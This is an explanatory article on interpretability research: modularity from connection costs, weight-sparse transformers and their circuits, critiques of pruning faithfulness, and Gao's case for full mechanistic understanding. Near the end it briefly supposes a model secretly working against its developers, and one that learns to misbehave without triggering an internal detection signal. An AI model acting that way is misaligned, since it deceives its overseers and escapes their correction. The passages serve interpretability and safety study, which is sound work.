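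In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found that penalising connections can produce modules even when the goal stays the same. They evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of a tiny artificial retina. Selecting for performance alone mostly produced tangled networks. When selection also penalised connections, the networks became much more modular and adapted to new goals faster.

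Both experiments used tasks that divide neatly in two, so they show that a search can find modules that suit the task, not that every task has them. Kashtan and Alon's circuits also had to satisfy one goal and then quickly adapt to the next, which rewards a structure that is easy to change. Text involves many shared subgoals, because many sentences require the same grammar, but a language model is trained on all its goals together. Erden and Faltings (2025) point out in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* that training reduces the average error over all the examples, so the weights settle at compromises between them.

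### Interfaces that clean up signals

John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, has made a related argument about the signals that pass between parts. His example is a signal buffer, an electronic component that passes on a 0 or a 1 unchanged but accepts a wider range of voltages than it puts out. If it reads anything below 1.5 volts as a 0 and then puts out less than 0.5 volts, noise of up to 1 volt between two buffers is harmless and can't build up along a chain of them. Wentworth concludes that components in large, robust systems need to accept less precise signals than they produce. Selection for robustness should therefore favour interfaces that clean up imprecise signals.

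He also gives a statistical reason to expect interfaces in trained networks. Once the range of signals between two components is fixed, each can have any internal settings compatible with that range, whatever the settings of the other. If 1,000 settings of the first component and 1,000 of the second fit one interface, a million combinations use it. If 100 and 2,000 fit another, only 200,000 combinations use that one. A training process equally likely to end at any working combination would be five times as likely to end with the first interface.

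Many of a network's weights can change without affecting its output on a particular input. For example, most text doesn't require a model to know where the Eiffel Tower is, so the weights that store this fact could change without affecting the output on that text. Parameter decomposition depends on this kind of freedom. Few weights may be free across a whole real task, because a network can use almost any spare capacity to reduce its error a little further.

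A bigger difficulty is that a neural network's digital arithmetic has almost no noise, so a network that only has to be accurate gains little from cleaning up its signals. ARC's ten-parameter network, for example, doesn't clean them up. Wentworth's argument is more convincing for systems whose search includes noise or varied conditions.

### Forcing most weights to zero

OpenAI researchers have tried something close to Clune's connection cost in language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few channels, which are the individual numbers in the residual stream. This makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many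 channels.

Training starts with an ordinary dense network, in which nearly all the weights differ from zero. After each update, the training program keeps the weights furthest from zero in every table of weights and sets the others to zero. If a table contained 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.9 and the program kept half, the result would be 0.8, 0, 0 and −0.9. A weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The program gradually reduces the share of weights it keeps, usually over the first half of training. At many points in the network, it also keeps only the largest quarter of the activations.

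Gao's note *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity* distinguishes this approach from sparse autoencoders. Activation sparsity, which the autoencoders are trained for, means that each feature is active only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means that most features don't connect to each other, and setting weights to zero is a straightforward way to guarantee it. In Simon's terms, this removes most of the interactions to check. It doesn't by itself divide the remaining interactions into separate groups, because a network with few connections can still link all its features together.

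To measure whether the models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark. They then pruned the model separately for each task. The pruning program gives every neuron and channel a switch and searches for the smallest set of them that still does the task well enough. The usual target corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. Anything switched off stays at its average activation over the training data.

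Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted the training data equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The reduction in connections matters most, because Arora and colleagues had already found a circuit with few neurons, but not few connections, in an ordinary model.

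### Closing a quotation mark

The clearest circuit in the paper by Gao and colleagues closes strings in Python code. If a string opens with a double quotation mark, the model has to close it with a double mark, and likewise for single marks. The circuit does this in two steps:

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first block become active. One is positive for either kind of mark and so detects that there is a mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
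2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to attend, and copies the second neuron's signal from there. A positive value favours a double closing mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

Suppose the head gives the opening mark a score of 5 and each of four other tokens a score of 0. The opening mark then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97 percent of the attention. If the second neuron's signal is −1, the head copies about −0.97, and the model closes the string with a single mark.

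The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node is a neuron or a channel, with reading from and writing to the residual stream counted separately. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person can list all their direct inputs and outputs. Some of these nodes also respond to other things in the training data, so the network still uses some units for more than one function.

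### Predicting errors from a circuit

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The model seems to track how deeply the brackets are nested. One attention head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, so its output is the average of a signal that marks opening brackets. A later head checks whether this average is above a threshold.

This mechanism should fail on long lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the threshold separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 2/40 = 0.05, so the model should treat it as flat. Gao and colleagues found this error in the full, unpruned model. They also put an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list, which made the model close the list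 with two brackets.

These results are strong because the researchers predicted the errors from the mechanism, which they could not have done from a description such as "the model counts brackets". Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

The bracket circuit is less tidy than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The short description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent roughly a day on each. They write that in more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

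### Whether pruning finds the real circuit

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. In two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. In the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found several signs that they didn't match what the full models were doing.

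One test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first name. In all the examples used for pruning, one name was male and the other female. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the pronoun to the first name, or by choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. The full model got 81 percent of these same-gender sentences right, so it can't have relied mainly on the second method.

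Drori ran the pruning program 100 times from different starting points, and 77 of the runs produced a circuit good enough on the original sentences. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the names had the same gender. They used the wrong method, even though they were small, readable and accurate on the sentences the program had used. The starting point alone could determine which method the program found.

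Drori also invented a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 percent accurate. The sensible version of the task needed about 10 nodes, so circuit size carries some information. But there was no reason for the full model to contain a circuit for the nonsense task, so pruning must have assembled one from parts that serve other purposes. In other circuits, some nodes responded to different inputs before and after pruning.

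These results weaken the claim that small circuits reveal a model's own method. However, Drori set unused nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori thinks using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but expects those circuits would have had around 100 nodes even for matching a pronoun to a name. Drori also stresses that the problem is with the pruning program, and not necessarily with sparse training. The bracket circuit is less open to this criticism because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model.

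A commenter on Drori's post suspects that pruning removes nodes that matter but cancel each other out. The commenter suggests testing random or deliberately damaging combinations of removals, as in parameter decomposition.

Other researchers have studied single weights, which avoids the problem of choosing a circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. This is close to Olah's hope that each weight might connect two things people understand. But explaining individual weights does not explain how the whole network behaves.

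### The cost of readable networks

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of the problem is that graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and they gain little from zeros scattered irregularly through a block. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks but only about 60 trillion on other arithmetic. Gao and colleagues expect that even chips designed for sparse models would be less efficient than chips for dense models, because they would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place.

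A company that trained only readable networks would therefore fall far behind its competitors. Gao and colleagues agree and consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way. They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is well below frontier scale, although widening a model without adding nonzero weights makes it both more capable and easier to interpret. In a comment on Gao's 2025 forum post announcing the paper, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach would scale, since the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals presumably involves much more than two neurons and two attention channels.

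Readable models could be useful even if they can't compete with ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues suggest building a series of them, up to about the ability of GPT-3, and using them to learn which kinds of circuit to look for in ordinary models. This would work only if sparse and dense models solve problems in similar ways. Both tend to predict the same tokens poorly, but that is weak evidence because they learned from the same data. Their shared mistake on long lists is stronger evidence, although it is only one case.

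Another reply is to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate activations between the two models before each attention layer and each block of neurons. Training rewards accurate translation, and it rewards the combined system for matching the dense model's output when the calculation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

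The researchers then changed a single channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one. In one test, they gave the dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark and set the channel to the value it would have for a single mark. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they tried to make the model treat a line beginning with "return" as if it began with "while". A "while" line should end in a colon, and the change made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the first test.

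These tests show that the bridges can help steer a dense model, but they don't show that the two models use the same circuit. Changing a direction that represents the type of quotation mark would steer the dense model even if it computed that direction differently from the sparse model. The tests also used a small, four-layer dense model. For frontier models, Gao and colleagues propose connecting a sparse model only for a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, because covering everything would take too much compute. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

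### Gao's case for full understanding

Gao explains why this work might be worth the effort in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay that does not necessarily represent the views of OpenAI's interpretability team. The first argument is an analogy with debugging software. A programmer can print a few values as a program runs, but each value reveals little and the overall picture may mislead. A debugger shows much more of the program's state, and programmers who start using one often notice that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects a mechanistic explanation to help in the same way when a model's behaviour fits several hypotheses, for example when the model might be secretly working against its developers.

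The second argument is that future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working than someone who knows only that it has worked so far.

Gao also thinks that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding without exactly defining it, and proposes two kinds of test. The first replaces a model's activations with activations simulated from the explanations, and checks whether performance suffers. Tigges and colleagues later ran a test like this on single neurons. The second checks whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient, ideally by replacing everything outside it with values from other inputs rather than averages. Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so for now researchers have to use weaker ones.

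Gao compares the sparse circuits with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small as evidence of progress. The GPT-2 circuit's 26 heads contain 1,664 attention channels (26 × 64), while the sparse circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that part of this improvement comes from studying models that OpenAI trained to be readable. Wang and colleagues had to work with a model that already existed.

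One commenter objects that full understanding is unattainable because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question isn't enough, since being certain of the answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter sees little difference between settling for a fairly robust answer and taking the pragmatic approach. Sparse training partly addresses the objection, because a person can check all 41 connections of the components that close a string. They would still have to follow those connections further to rule out more distant influences.

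Another commenter defends Gao's goal as a way to correct the cause of bad behaviour. If developers train against a signal of bad behaviour inside a model, the model may learn to behave badly without producing that signal. A deeper explanation might be harder to evade. The commenter thinks a research programme is promising if it could succeed with ten years of effort and a lot of help from AI, even if its current results look very limited. Gao's next, more modest target is an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.
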